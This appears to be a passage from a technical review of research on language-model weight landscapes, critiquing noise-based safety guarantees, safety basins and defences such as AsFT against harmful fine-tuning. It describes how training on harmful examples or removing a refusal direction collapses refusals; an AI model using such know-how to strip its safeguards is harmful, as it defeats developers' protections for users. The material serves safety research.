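Some of RandOpt's gain also comes from better formatting. A strict checker marks a correct number as wrong if the model doesn't put it after the required symbols. On GSM8K with Qwen2.5-3B, RandOpt gained 19.0 percentage points from problems that the original model had answered correctly but in the wrong format, and 12.3 points from problems that it had got wrong. Gan and Isola found that much of GRPO's gain came from formatting too.

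### The same gains without changing the weights

In *Rethinking Neural Thickets Without Weight Perturbations*, Dufour, Gardès and colleagues (2026) reproduced the gains and then tested how much of the weight noise they could leave out. On Countdown, OLMo-3-7B-Instruct scored 66.6% unchanged and 90.8% with RandOpt. Adding noise to a single block recovered much of this gain, whichever block they chose, and adding it to one component of the first block recovered at least 85% of the gain.

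Dufour and colleagues then left the weights unchanged and added noise to the model's logits instead. A logit is the score a language model gives each token in its vocabulary at each step, and tokens with higher logits are more probable. The researchers drew one random number for each token and added the same numbers to the logits at every step and for every question. One draw might make "therefore" a little more likely and "so" a little less. They treated each draw as a noisy copy of the model, kept the best 50 copies and took a vote among their answers.

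A matched comparison tested weight noise and output noise on four models and seven tasks, with 5,000 draws each. The results were statistically indistinguishable in 22 of the 28 cases. Output noise was clearly better in three cases, all in mathematics, and clearly worse in three others, two in ordering the sentences of a story and one in chemistry. In a smaller search with 1,000 draws, output noise raised OLMo's score on a set of competition mathematics problems from 63.3% to 81.3%, while weight noise raised it to 74.7%.

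Voting can produce such gains even if no single copy is better than the original. Suppose each copy has a 40% chance of answering a question correctly and a 10% chance of giving each of six wrong answers. If the copies err independently, the most common answer among 50 copies is right more than 99% of the time. Voting can help even when adding noise to the weights leaves the score unchanged, because an unchanged score only means that about as many answers turn from wrong to right as from right to wrong.

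Ordinary random sampling can provide the same variety. Dufour and colleagues sampled 50 answers from the unmodified OLMo model and took the most common one. This method scored 92.0% on Countdown, against 91.8% with weight noise. The noise had seemed necessary because Gan and Isola had reported only 66.8% for voting on the same model and task.

Selection matters more for weak models. On Countdown with Qwen2.5-1.5B, plain sampling and voting reached 24.9%, weight noise 33.2% and output noise 40.4%. A noisy copy keeps the same noise on every question, so its score on the selection problems can carry over to new ones, whereas ordinary sampling draws fresh randomness each time. Selection can also favor copies that score better without getting better at the task. On the chemistry task, which asks for the class of a reaction, both kinds of noise raised Qwen2.5-3B from 7.0% to 31.9%, exactly the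 score for always naming the most common class.

The individual copies were not much better than the original on Countdown. The best noisy copy of OLMo gained 11 points on the problems used to select it but only 2.4 on new ones. Averaging the weights of the selected copies into one model gave 68.4%, less than two points above the original, so nearly all of the gain came from the vote.

These experiments refute the claim that the gains require expert weights near the original ones. Plain sampling adds no parameters. A fixed output bias could be counted as a parameter, and choosing it as a search in a smaller space, but the bias adds no computation inside the network.

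Dufour and colleagues accept that useful structure may still exist near the pretrained weights. Their language models had at most about 7 billion weights, whereas Gan and Isola measured the density of improvements in models with up to 32 billion. The argument that weight noise acts like a simple shift of the logits also holds only for small noise. A linear approximation correctly predicted 89.7% of the changes in the top token at a noise level of 0.001, but only 47.2% at 0.004 and 25.3% at 0.006. The density measurements used 0.005, where the approximation is poor.

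### Fine-tuning as a constant push

Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *On Potentiality and Actuality of Foundation Models*, studied what fine-tuning adds to a model's internal computation. They worked mainly with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a common method that freezes the original weights and trains a small correction ΔW to each weight matrix. If z is the vector that enters a matrix for a particular input, and μ is the average of z over many inputs, the correction adds

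ΔW z = ΔW μ + ΔW (z − μ).

The term ΔW μ is the same for every input, while ΔW (z − μ) varies. Gröger and colleagues trained LoRA corrections for 18 models on 17 tasks, mostly multiple-choice questions and text classification, and tested each term alone. The constant term preserved 85% of the gain from fine-tuning. The varying term preserved 61%, and two other ways of removing the constant part preserved 84% and 75%. The constant term is therefore sufficient for most of the gain, but often not necessary for it.

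They also trained a constant push directly, learning one vector per layer and adding it to the model's internal state at every position for every input. This gave an average accuracy of 74.6%, compared with 74.5% for LoRA, 71.8% for fine-tuning all the weights and 62.0% for the original models. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, the vectors have about 43,000 trained parameters, compared with 9.2 million for the LoRA correction.

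The push raised accuracy by 12.4 points on the task it was trained for and lowered it by an average of 0.4 points on the other 16. A random vector of the same length lowered accuracy on those 16 tasks by the same average amount. A model can therefore learn a task while losing almost none of its other abilities, at least on tests of this kind. The 17 tasks did not include refusing harmful requests.

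Gröger and colleagues also repeated the random search, but judged each noisy copy alone, without a vote. They made 300 noisy copies at each of several noise levels, chose the 20 that scored best on 32 problems, and retested those 20 on 64 new problems. A copy counted as an expert if it gained at least 10 points on the new problems and still wrote fluently.

On GSM8K they found experts in 12 of the 18 models. In Qwen2.5-3B and Qwen3.5-9B, 87% of the retested copies qualified as experts, but in ten models the share was at most 3%. It was 12% in the largest model, Qwen3.6-27B, so experts do not simply become more common with size, though a strong model also has less room to gain 10 points. These results show that single noisy copies can do better on new problems, which the Countdown experiments gave little reason to expect. In Qwen2.5-3B, however, some of these experts may only have fixed the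 layout of their answers.

The search did much worse on nine other behaviours, such as answering in bullet points or repeating the input, finding experts for only 12 of the 162 combinations of model and behaviour. Gröger and colleagues suggest that noise produces an expert when it pushes the model's internal state into the region that produces the behaviour. They estimated the size of each region by stretching and rotating the trained push until it no longer produced the behaviour. The search found experts for none of the combinations with the narrowest quarter of regions and for 17% of those with the widest quarter. This supports the explanation, although the search usually found no expert even when the region was wide.

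### Does fine-tuning select or add behaviour?

Much of what fine-tuning achieves on these tasks seems to come from selecting among things the model can already do. Voting over a frozen model's answers can work only if the right answer is already among them. A push that is the same for every input adds no new way to distinguish inputs, so the differences between answers must come from the original network.

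A constant push can also store new facts, so its success does not prove selection. Gröger and colleagues trained one to hold about 200 entries of an arbitrary table. The two cases differ in how well the model performs on inputs unlike the training examples. For behaviours such as answering in French or as a pirate, training on eight examples gave 59% as much improvement on new questions as training on 80. For a table that assigned a word to each letter of the alphabet, training on eight letters gave 28% correct answers for those letters and 0.1% for the other 18.

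Fine-tuning can also add an ability that a constant push cannot. In one test, the models had to count the vowels in a list of made-up words and give the remainder when the count is divided by three. A constant push scored near the one-in-three rate of guessing, while a large LoRA correction reached 55% on Llama-3.2-3B and 52% on Qwen2.5-1.5B. Across six such rules and four models, a constant push succeeded only where a simple linear classifier could already predict the answer from the original model's internal state.

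A constant correction can select a behaviour only if pretraining has already supplied it. Gröger and colleagues tested OLMo-2-7B on answering in 42 non-Latin writing systems. After 9 billion tokens of pretraining, LoRA could teach the model at least 40 of them, but the constant part of its correction alone produced none. After 105 billion tokens, the constant part alone produced between 37 and 40.

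None of these three studies tests preference training. Gan and Isola used PPO and GRPO to raise benchmark scores, Dufour and colleagues did not fine-tune their language models, and Gröger and colleagues trained their corrections on example answers. Many of the models Gröger and colleagues started from had already been through preference training. For OLMo-2-7B, the constant part kept 81% of LoRA's gain when training began from the SFT version, just before DPO, and 88% when it began from the version just after DPO, a difference well within the uncertainty. This result concerns what the model learns after DPO, and DPO's own update could have a different structure. Preference training often shapes a model's tone and manner. The closest behaviours in the random search were answering as a pirate and as a grumpy critic, and noise produced no expert at either in any of the 18 models.

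## What a noise test can guarantee about a fine-tuning update

A noise test measures how much random disturbance a model tolerates on average, but developers want to know what fine-tuning will do. Chen and colleagues connect the two with a theorem. If a model still scores well under noise, the theorem limits how much of that score any update of a given length can remove, whatever its direction or training data. The theorem is correct, but at the noise level they tested it is useful only for updates shorter than about 0.01, and the shortest fine-tuning update they measured has a length of 0.071.

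### Why an averaged score changes slowly

The theorem comes from randomized smoothing, a way of protecting image classifiers against tampered images. The classifier labels many noisy copies of an image and returns the most common label. In *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (2019), Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter proved the tightest possible guarantee for this method. Chen and colleagues keep the mathematics but add the noise to a language model's weights.

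Let S(θ) be the benchmark score, between 0 and 1, of a model with weights θ. The smoothed score is

S̄(θ) = the average of S(θ + ε), where ε is Gaussian noise with standard deviation s on every weight.

The score S can jump, because a tiny change in the weights may turn a right answer into a wrong one. The smoothed score changes gradually, because it averages S over a cloud of points centred on θ. A small update shifts this cloud only slightly, so the old and new clouds largely overlap and the two averages cover mostly the same models. This holds for any S. *Lipschitz Thinking* (2026), a review of provably robust networks, likewise states that the limit on how fast the smoothed score can change depends only on the noise level.

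The cloud has the same width, s, in every direction. An update of length r moves its centre by r, so the clouds before and after the update differ only along the direction of the update. Their overlap therefore depends on r/s and not on the number of weights.

Suppose that the benchmark has a single question, so that every point in weight space is either a success or a failure, and that the smoothed score is p before the update. The update lowers this score the most when a flat wall at right angles to the update separates the two, with all the successes on the near side and all the failures beyond it. Any other arrangement with the same p has some failures on the near side and some successes on the far side. Swapping equal amounts of the two keeps p the same but lowers the score after the update, because the shifted cloud has relatively more of its mass beyond the wall.

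Let Φ(x) be the share of a standard bell curve that lies below x, and let Φ⁻¹ be its inverse. For example, Φ(1.28) is about 0.9, so Φ⁻¹(0.9) is about 1.28. If a share p of the cloud lies on the near side, the wall must stand s · Φ⁻¹(p) ahead of the centre. The update moves the centre toward the wall by r. Dividing the remaining distance by s gives the share of the new cloud that is still on the near side, so

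S̄(θ + update) ≥ Φ( Φ⁻¹(p) − r/s ).

Cohen and colleagues point out that nobody can prove a better bound from p, r and s alone, because the true boundary might be the flat wall. The proof in *Provably Robust Deep Learning via Adversarially Trained Smoothed Classifiers* (2019) covers any score between 0 and 1, so the bound also holds for benchmarks with many questions.

### The bound in numbers

With noise of s = 0.003, Qwen2.5-7B still refused at least 90% of harmful requests on average, so p = 0.9. The table gives the guaranteed refusal rate of the noisy model after an update, with two higher values of p for comparison:

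| Update norm r | r/s | p = 0.9 | p = 0.99 | p = 0.999 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.33 | 0.83 | 0.98 | 0.997 |
| 0.003 | 1 | 0.61 | 0.91 | 0.98 |
| 0.01 | 3.3 | 0.02 | 0.16 | 0.40 |
| 0.071 | 23.7 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The zeros in the last row are rounded. For p = 0.9, the exact value has more than a hundred zeros after the decimal point. Chen and colleagues give 0.01 as the size of the "guaranteed region", but at that distance the theorem guarantees only that the noisy model will refuse at least 2% of harmful requests.

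Testing more noisy copies would hardly extend the guarantee. Cohen and colleagues calculated the distance over which the smoothed score can be guaranteed to stay above one half. With 100,000 copies, that distance is at most about 4s, even if every copy succeeds. For s = 0.003 the limit is 0.012, and reaching 0.071 would take more than 10¹²⁰ copies.

Stronger noise would help more, because the guaranteed radius grows in proportion to s if p stays the same. Guaranteeing a score of one half after an update of 0.071, starting from p = 0.9, would require an s of about 0.055, but Qwen2.5-7B solves no coding problems even at s = 0.006.

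### The model with noise and the model without it

Both sides of the inequality describe models with noise added to their weights, but developers normally deploy the fine-tuned weights without noise. Strictly, the theorem applies to a service that adds fresh noise to the weights before each answer. It doesn't limit how badly the noiseless model might perform, because a single setting of the weights contributes nothing to an average over all the noisy ones.

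Chen and colleagues use a second theorem to get from the average to a single noisy copy. The theorem requires a Lipschitz constant for the original score, which limits how fast the score can change as the weights move. They do not supply one, and a score that counts right and wrong answers has none because it changes in jumps. Even with a suitable constant, the result would describe one noisy copy, not the noiseless model.

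*Certified Neural Network Watermarks with Randomized Smoothing* (Bansal, Chiang and colleagues, 2022) is an earlier use of smoothing on weights, meant to help owners of image classifiers recognize stolen copies. The researchers trained a network to give a fixed label to images with text stamped on them, and used this behavior as a watermark. For CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, they could guarantee that if the weights moved by no more than 1, the median noisy copy would give the fixed label to at least 51% of the stamped images.

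A thief's fine-tuning soon moves the weights further than that. At a low learning rate, the first pass through the data moved them by 2.85. After 50 passes, the noisy copies still labelled 100% of the stamped images as trained, far beyond what the theorem guaranteed. Without noise, the same network labelled only 9.4% of them that way, about what guessing would give. Another attack, which trained the network on the original's labels while penalizing large weights, had the opposite effect, with 0% labelled as trained with noise and 27% without, so a result for either version doesn't reliably predict the result for the other.

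### How long real updates are

With s = 0.003 and 7 billion weights, a typical noise vector has a length of 251. Chen and colleagues treat this as the radius of the basin and compare it with the distances between related models:

| Change | Update norm | Share of 251 |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, trained on harmful examples | 0.071 | 0.03% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, trained on Alpaca, lower learning rate | 0.25 | 0.1% |
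| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, trained on Alpaca, higher learning rate | 3.14 | 1.3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, pretrained to instruct | 25.98 | 10% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to its long-context version | 152.06 | 61% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B to DeepSeek's distilled model | 358.99 | 143% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 1,820.83 | 725% |

Alpaca is a set of everyday instructions with example answers. The update from the pretrained to the instruct model combines supervised fine-tuning (SFT) with preference training, and the table includes no run that uses preference training alone.

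A table in Chen and colleagues' paper contradicts their conclusion that common fine-tuning stays inside the basin, though outside the guaranteed region. The table includes a distilled model that DeepSeek made by fine-tuning Qwen2.5-Math-7B on reasoning written by its much larger R1 model. The distilled model is a distance of 251 from Qwen2.5-Math-7B, well outside the basin's supposed radius, but can still solve difficult mathematics problems. The radius comes from noise tests on a different model, so the basin around Qwen2.5-Math-7B may be wider. The paper also does not report which older abilities the distilled model kept.

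The smallest update in the table comes from the training most likely to damage refusals. Distance from the starting weights may therefore be a poor measure of danger, since it would rank this run as the safest.

### Why long noise moves so little in any one direction

An update of 3.14 is about 80 times shorter than noise that the model tolerates, yet about 300 times longer than the distance at which the guarantee has nearly vanished. The noise vector is long only because it combines 7 billion small perpendicular moves. Along any direction fixed in advance, the noise moves the weights by only about 0.003, while the update moves them 3.14 along its own direction. Noise would match that only in a draw about a thousand standard deviations from the average, which never happens in practice. Even the update of 0.071 is almost 24 standard deviations long. The noise test therefore never samples a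 model like the fine-tuned one, and an update norm below the basin radius does not show that the update is safe.

*Robustness of classifiers* (Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard, 2016) shows, for changes to images, that when the boundary between two answers is nearly flat, a step in a random direction must be about √d times as long as the shortest step across the boundary, where d is the number of dimensions. For 7 billion weights, √d is about 84,000. If random steps first reach the edge of a basin at a length of 251, the nearest part of the edge could be only 0.003 away.

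Fawzi and colleagues also considered steps that an adversary chooses freely within a random subspace of m dimensions. The shortest harmful step in that subspace is about √(d/m) times as long as the shortest one in the full d-dimensional space. If fine-tuning were confined to a random subspace with 1% of the dimensions, the shortest harmful step would be only about ten times as long.

There is reason to expect harmful steps this short in practice. Suppose that 10% of the noisy copies at s = 0.003 comply with a particular harmful request. By the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality, at least half of all the noisy copies must then lie within 0.0038 of weights that comply. *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* (2019) applies this inequality to image classifiers. In two of its examples, calculations that assumed a flat boundary predicted errors at distances of 0.081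 and 0.246 from the clean image. A deliberate search found them at 0.159 and 0.189, so both predictions were right to within a factor of two.

### The same comparison in terms of curvature

Noise moves the weights by about s in every principal direction, so near a point where the gradient is zero, it raises the loss on average by ½s² times the sum of the principal curvatures. A fine-tuning update of length r raises the loss by ½r² times the curvature in the direction of the update.

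Take a model with a million weights, a curvature of 1,000 in ten principal directions and a curvature of 0.001 in all the others. The curvatures add up to about 11,000, so their average is 0.011. A random step of length 1 raises the loss by 0.0055 nats on average, while a step of length 1 along one of the sharp directions raises it by 500. (No real loss would follow the quadratic formula that far, but the ratio is what matters.)

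Suppose we define the edge of this model's basin as the point where the loss has risen by 0.05 nats. Random noise reaches the edge at a length of about 3. An update along a sharp direction reaches it at 0.01, and an update along a flat direction reaches it at about 10. A short update can therefore seriously damage the model, while an update several times longer than the noise can leave it almost unharmed. This would explain how a model like DeepSeek's can lie outside the noise radius and still work.

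Measurements on real language models suggest a similarly uneven mix of curvatures. *Importance-Guided Basis Selection for Low-Rank Decomposition of Large Language Models* (2026) found that the curvatures in a Llama 2-7B model fine-tuned on mathematics, sorted by size, fell off roughly as a power law, with a few large values and many small ones. The measurement covered only changes to the 128 largest singular values of each weight matrix (the strengths of its main components) and left out interactions between layers.

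Real models are also not at a minimum of the loss. *Hessian Spectral Analysis at Foundation Model Scale* (2026) estimated the curvatures of an OpenAI open-weight model with about 120 billion parameters on Wikipedia text, and found some very large negative ones, which are directions where the loss curves downward. The estimate is rough, but negative curvatures matter here because they cancel positive ones in the sum. Noise may therefore raise the loss only slightly on average, even if the loss curves sharply upward in many individual directions. The slope also matters wherever the gradient is not zero. Noise is as likely to go uphill as downhill, so the effect of the slope averages out, but an update that happens to point uphill for an old ability raises the loss on that ability by the slope's full effect.

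### Does useful fine-tuning do less harm than noise?

The theorem does not cover real updates, so Chen and colleagues add an assumption. They argue that fine-tuning on data similar to the original training data should harm existing abilities no more than random noise does, because it is meant to improve the model. If they are right, a model that tolerates noise of a given size would also tolerate a fine-tuning update of that size on such data.

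Training lowers the loss on the new data, and that loss does not penalize damage to abilities the new data don't exercise. Random noise is chosen without regard to the outputs, so nearly all of its length lies in directions that hardly affect them. Training instead moves the weights in directions that do affect the outputs, and an old ability may depend on the same directions.

Chen and colleagues' own results on a small model count against the premise if we compare noise and updates of the same length. They trained a model with 127 million weights on web text. Noise of 0.01 on every weight, with a total length of about 113, raised its loss on that text from 3.05 to 3.13 nats. Fine-tuning on Alpaca also raised the loss to 3.13, with an update only about 1.1 long. Updates of that length raised it to 4.27 for mathematics, 4.90 for C4 and 5.04 for code. C4 consists of ordinary web pages, so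 it should have been among the least harmful choices. Noise had to be at least 250 times as long as the C4 update to do as much damage.

This is a very small model, and the measure is loss, which rises before answers change. A large model may tolerate much larger updates. One could also weaken the premise to say that fine-tuning runs are usually short enough to do less harm than noise of length 251. That may often be true, but it depends on the dataset and learning rate, so a developer would have to check it for each new kind of training. The table has no separate case for preference training.

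Chen and colleagues argue that the guaranteed region is small because the guarantee covers the worst possible direction. Ordinary fine-tuning does not follow that direction, so it can go much further without doing harm. This is a fair defence of fine-tuning outside the region, and it is supported by the watermark that survived noise well beyond its guarantee. But it also means that safety depends on the update's direction. Neither the theorem nor the basin radius gives any information about direction, so an update between 0.01 and 251 in length may be harmless or disastrous.

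They also expect the gap to close as models grow. Larger models have wider basins, and in the theory of extremely wide networks, the update needed to learn a new task shrinks as the network widens. Eventually all fine-tuning might fall within the guaranteed radius. In their measurements, though, going from 7 billion to 32 billion weights less than doubled the basin's width in s. Doubling s would extend the distance at which the noisy model is guaranteed to refuse half of all harmful requests from about 0.004 to 0.008, which is far short of 0.071. They accept that the theory does not yet apply to present models.

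A noise test could guarantee more about a particular update if the noise were stronger in that update's direction. If the noise has standard deviation s_u in that direction, r/s_u replaces r/s in the bound. To guarantee a score of one half after the longer Alpaca run, starting from p = 0.9, s_u would have to be about 2.45, while the noise in every other direction could stay at 0.003. This would lengthen a typical noise vector only from about 251.00 to 251.01. Whether the model would still score 0.9 with the extra noise depends almost entirely on how quickly its abilities decline in that direction, which a test with equal noise on every weight cannot measure.

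## Experiments that move the weights in chosen directions

Adding equal noise to every weight hardly tests the direction that a particular fine-tuning run takes, so researchers also choose directions deliberately. They search for the direction that raises the loss fastest, reuse the directions of actual fine-tuning runs, or follow the straight line between two trained models. In each case they add α · v to the weights, where v is the chosen direction and α scales the step, and rerun the benchmarks at each α. These steps usually do far more damage than noise of the same length, because the noise is spread thinly over billions of directions.

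### The steepest direction

Chen and colleagues used gradient steps to search for the direction that raised the loss most, resetting its length after each step to match the noise in their random tests. In Llama, Qwen and Mistral models, the scores for general knowledge, mathematics, coding and refusals all reached their worst values at the smallest step tested along that direction, and the four curves coincided.

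The smallest step was probably long. If the steps were spaced as in the noise test, it was α = 0.0005, which is a length of about 42 in a model with 7 billion weights. The whole update from the pretrained Qwen2.5-7B to its instruct version has a length of only about 26. A random step of length 42 leaves the scores almost unchanged, so direction matters a great deal. But the experiment shows only that the edge in the worst direction lies within 42 of the original weights, so the distance could be 40 or 0.01.

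### The directions of three fine-tuning runs

Chen and colleagues then took the updates from three kinds of fine-tuning of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, stretched each to the length of the noise, and moved the model along them. The table also gives the length of each original update and the α at which the fine-tuned model itself would lie. (The lengths come from a separate part of the paper, so the runs may differ slightly.)

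| Direction | Update norm | α of the fine-tuned model | Effect of moving along it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Official long-context version | 152 | 0.0018 | Much like random noise |
| Alpaca, higher learning rate | 3.14 | 0.00004 | Narrower basin with steeper walls |
| Harmful examples | 0.071 | 0.0000008 | Refusals collapse, other abilities survive |

The results for the harmful direction contradict the paper's claim that harmful fine-tuning moves in nearly the worst direction and so degrades the model's abilities. Moving the weights in the worst direction destroyed the model's abilities as well as its refusals, while moving them in the harmful direction mainly destroyed refusals. The basin was also narrow for refusals and wide for general knowledge in the direction of training on insecure code.

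For Alpaca and the harmful examples, the curves mostly describe models that no fine-tuning run produced. With steps of 0.0005, the first point after the origin is about 13 times as far out as the longer Alpaca update and about 590 times as far out as the harmful one. The curves show what would happen if the weights kept moving in a straight line, but training might change direction long before reaching these distances, since the gradient changes as the weights move.

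Rescaling all updates to the same length also makes long ones look safer relative to short ones. Suppose two runs each move the weights by 1 in a direction that damages refusals. The first also moves them by 150 in directions that have no effect, and the second by 3. The two fine-tuned models are equally damaged. If we rescale both updates to a length of 42, however, the harmful part is 0.28 in the long update and about 13 in the short one, so the short update looks almost fifty times as dangerous. The long-context direction may resemble noise partly because so much of it consists of movement that does no harm.

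Chen and colleagues attribute the difference to the data. They call the long-context training benign because its data resembled the model's original training data more than Alpaca does. This is plausible, but if the long-context data included refusals, training on it would have preserved the model's refusals directly, whatever the shape of the landscape.

### Fine-tuning paths and the safety basin

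Peng and colleagues first measured the attack success rate along the line from the pretrained Llama-2-7B to Llama-2-7B-chat, which covers both SFT and RLHF. They found a region around the chat model where refusals stayed at the same level. This surprised them because a little fine-tuning can remove a model's refusals, so they had thought the chat model might sit on a sharp corner of the landscape. The result led them to try random directions, where they found the safety basin.

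It also partly fills a gap left by Wang's experiments, which followed similar lines but measured only the likelihood of Wikipedia text. In Llama 2, at least, one can undo a little of the combined update without losing refusals. One cannot tell from the line how much of this stability comes from RLHF.

The next experiment fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-chat on 100 harmful examples, saving the weights after each of five passes through the data. A random plane would have shown almost no movement, so the weights were plotted on a plane through three models: the original, the one trained on harmful examples, and one trained on the same examples plus 100 examples of safe behaviour. On this plane, each pass of harmful training moved the weights further from the original model, until they left the region where the model refuses. The model trained on the mixture stayed inside that region.

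On the full list of 520 harmful requests, the attack success rate was 95.4% after training on harmful examples alone and 0.2%, or one request, after training on the mixture. On the shorter list of 80 requests, the rate was 100% after training on harmful examples alone. Vicuna's rates were similar, at more than 96% after training on harmful examples alone and 1.3% after training on the mixture.

The mixed run involved four times as many example presentations, with ten passes over 200 examples rather than five over 100. The safe examples evidently changed the outcome of the training. But they also trained the behaviour that the test measures, so we would expect them to help even if no basin existed.

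### Does leaving the basin explain the failure?

Peng and colleagues define the safety basin by the attack success rate, so their claim that a fine-tuned model stays safe as long as it remains within the basin is true by definition. A model that no longer refuses is outside the basin, and any path to it from a model that refuses must cross the edge. They also drew their plane through the failed model, which guaranteed that the plot would contain an unsafe region with the end of the path in it.

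The basin can explain the failure only if a developer can locate its edge without already knowing the outcome. Noise tests can measure a radius without that knowledge, but the radius gives the wrong answer because it puts the harmful update of Chen and colleagues deep inside the basin. (They don't list a refusal rate for that exact update, but refusals collapse rapidly in its direction.) The edge along the fine-tuning run's direction might give the right answer, but a developer learns that direction only by fine-tuning.

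The plots also show how refusals change along a path. If the refusal rate stays level and then drops steeply, a model can pass every safety test shortly before it fails. A developer who tests the model after each training pass could stop in time, but could not tell from a perfect score how close the model is to the drop. The plots are useful as a warning, but they don't explain why harmful examples move the model toward the drop while mixed examples do not.

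### AsFT and the alignment direction

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *AsFT*, tried to find a safe direction in advance. They define the alignment direction as

d_aligned = weights of the aligned model − weights of the unaligned model,

where the unaligned model is usually the pretrained one. For a chat model, this is the sum of all the updates after pretraining, including any preference training. They then measured how far three models could move in this direction and in a harmful fine-tuning direction before losing safety, in relative units:

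| Model | Alignment direction | Harmful direction | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 0.1287 | 0.0099 | 13 |
| Qwen-2-7B | 0.6594 | 0.0149 | 44 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.3069 | 0.0046 | 67 |

They call the resulting shape a "narrow safety basin", long in the alignment direction and thin across it. To keep fine-tuning inside, they split the update ΔW into a part along the alignment direction and a part at right angles to it, and penalize the second part:

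total loss = task loss + λ · ‖part of ΔW at right angles to d_aligned‖².

In most experiments λ is 1. The penalty needs no safety examples, only the two sets of weights.

They tested AsFT on four models, with four ordinary tasks (classifying film reviews, classifying news, school mathematics and following instructions) and four sources of harmful examples. By default, they trained Llama-2-7B-Chat to classify news on 1,000 examples, 10% of them harmful. The main comparison was with Safe LoRA, an earlier method that projects the finished update onto a subspace derived from the same weight difference. Each cell gives the percentage of unsafe answers, then the accuracy on the task:

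| Average over | Plain SFT | Safe LoRA | AsFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five shares of harmful data, 0% to 20% | 21.5 / 83.3 | 6.8 / 81.0 | 4.1 / 83.8 |
| Four sources of harmful data | 17.8 / 84.0 | 7.6 / 82.0 | 6.7 / 83.6 |
| Four tasks | 35.5 / 63.1 | 14.5 / 62.2 | 6.9 / 65.6 |
| Four models | 43.1 / 88.3 | 12.2 / 84.8 | 7.6 / 87.8 |

AsFT greatly reduced unsafe answers with almost no loss of accuracy. It was not always the best method. For example, another did slightly better on film reviews, and even plain SFT gave only 2.4% unsafe answers when the news data contained no harmful examples. AsFT was still clearly better on average, so it works in these settings, but the explanation for why it works is doubtful.

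### Why being at right angles is not the problem

Yang and colleagues argue that harmful updates are mainly at right angles to the alignment direction. As evidence, they report an average cosine similarity of 0.00063 between the two, compared with 0.0085 for random directions. A cosine of zero means a right angle, so random directions are almost at right angles to the alignment direction too. Yet many experiments show that random steps of modest size do no harm.

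By the reported cosines, 99.99996% of the harmful update's squared length lies at right angles to the alignment direction, and so does 99.993% of a random step's. The small difference between these shares can't explain why one destroys refusals and the other doesn't. (The random figure is itself puzzling. Over 7 billion weights, a typical cosine would be about 0.00001, so they may have averaged over smaller blocks.)

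The harmful directions must therefore be a small part of the space perpendicular to the alignment direction, and most of the rest is harmless. Random noise moves the weights only slightly along the harmful directions. Fine-tuning on harmful examples moves them mostly along those directions, because this lowers the training loss.

If the alignment direction d_aligned is a single direction in the full weight space, AsFT's penalty covers practically the whole update, so it almost equals λ times the squared update norm. AsFT would then work mainly by keeping fine-tuning close to the starting weights. Yang and colleagues also tried penalizing only movement along the alignment direction, which did not reduce unsafe answers. They take this as evidence for their choice of direction, but such a penalty would restrict almost none of the update. A better test would be to replace the alignment direction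 with a random one. If AsFT still worked as well, the choice of direction would not matter.

Models fine-tuned with AsFT gave unsafe answers 4.1% of the time, compared with 14.5% for Lisa, which also limits drift from the starting weights. This is some evidence against the simple explanation that AsFT works only by limiting drift, although Lisa differs from a plain penalty in other ways. AsFT's penalty treats forward and backward movement along the alignment direction the same, even though moving all the way back would restore the pretrained model, which has no safety training.

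A variant of AsFT for cases where the pretrained weights are unavailable gives better evidence that direction matters. It derives harmful directions from harmful data and steers fine-tuning away from them. Across five training set sizes, it lowered the average share of unsafe answers from 14.8% to 9.0%, with accuracy unchanged at about 84%. The standard version, which restricts nearly all movement of the weights, lowered it further, to 3.2%, on the same tests.

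### Can a filter separate harmful from useful changes?

Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Subspaces are Not Linearly Distinct*, tested the broader idea that safety occupies its own directions in weight space. For each weight matrix, they took the change from the pretrained to the aligned model and treated its strongest components as a candidate safety subspace. They then fine-tuned five Llama and Qwen models on mathematics, harmful answers, or a mixture of the two, and compared each update with the subspace.

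For both useful and harmful updates, the subspace contained about the same share of the update's squared length as a random subspace of equal size would. When the researchers kept only the part of an update inside the subspace, however, mathematics training improved mathematics more than the same amount of a random subspace did, and harmful training made the model more harmful. With the mixed data, removing the part inside the subspace lowered both harmfulness and mathematics scores. Compared with removing random components, it lowered mathematics scores more but did not make the model any safer.

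The subspace thus seems to contain directions to which the model's behaviour is generally sensitive. Ponkshe and colleagues also compared the main directions of the updates and found that the harmful update overlapped more with the mathematics update than with the alignment update. They repeated the weight experiments on a model whose safety training used only DPO and got the same results, so their study is one of the few direct tests of preference training in weight space.

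These results can be consistent with AsFT, where harmful changes were especially effective inside a subspace built from the alignment update. A subspace contains many directions, so a harmful update can lie within it and still be at right angles to the alignment update. Another difference is that Ponkshe and colleagues cut components out of a finished update, whereas AsFT applies its penalty during training, when the model can still learn the task in another way. Their results are therefore strong evidence against filtering updates after training, but weaker evidence against penalties during training.

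A more specific direction comes from the model's internal state. Other researchers had found that removing a single "refusal direction" from this state largely stops a chat model from refusing. *Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates* (2026) confirms this on four models. Removing the refusal direction reduced refusals from at least 92% to at most 6%, while removing a random direction changed nothing. Fine-tuning on a few harmful examples moved the weights 2.1 to 2.5 times as much along the refusal direction as along a random one. The update is modestly concentrated along the refusal direction, but the internal state has thousands of dimensions, so most of the update lies in other directions.

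### Finding the edge along each direction

If the distance to the edge depends on direction, one can measure it separately for each direction that fine-tuning is likely to use. Jin, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *From Weeks to Hours*, published such a method. Their aim was to choose good training examples for mathematical, medical and scientific reasoning, and they did not test safety. The search works as follows:

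1. Train a small LoRA correction briefly on a few examples, and extract a handful of mutually perpendicular directions from it.
2. Move the original weights along one direction in small steps, measuring the average loss, for as long as it keeps rising steadily.
3. Fit a smooth curve to these losses.
4. Find the inflection point, where the curve's second derivative is zero, and take this as the edge.
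5. Repeat for the other directions.

Near the bottom of a valley the loss curves upward, so each step raises it by more than the last. Further out, the loss levels off because the model's predictions can't get much worse, and the curvature becomes negative. The inflection point separates the two parts. Take a loss of

2 + 8 · (1 − exp(−x²/2w²)),

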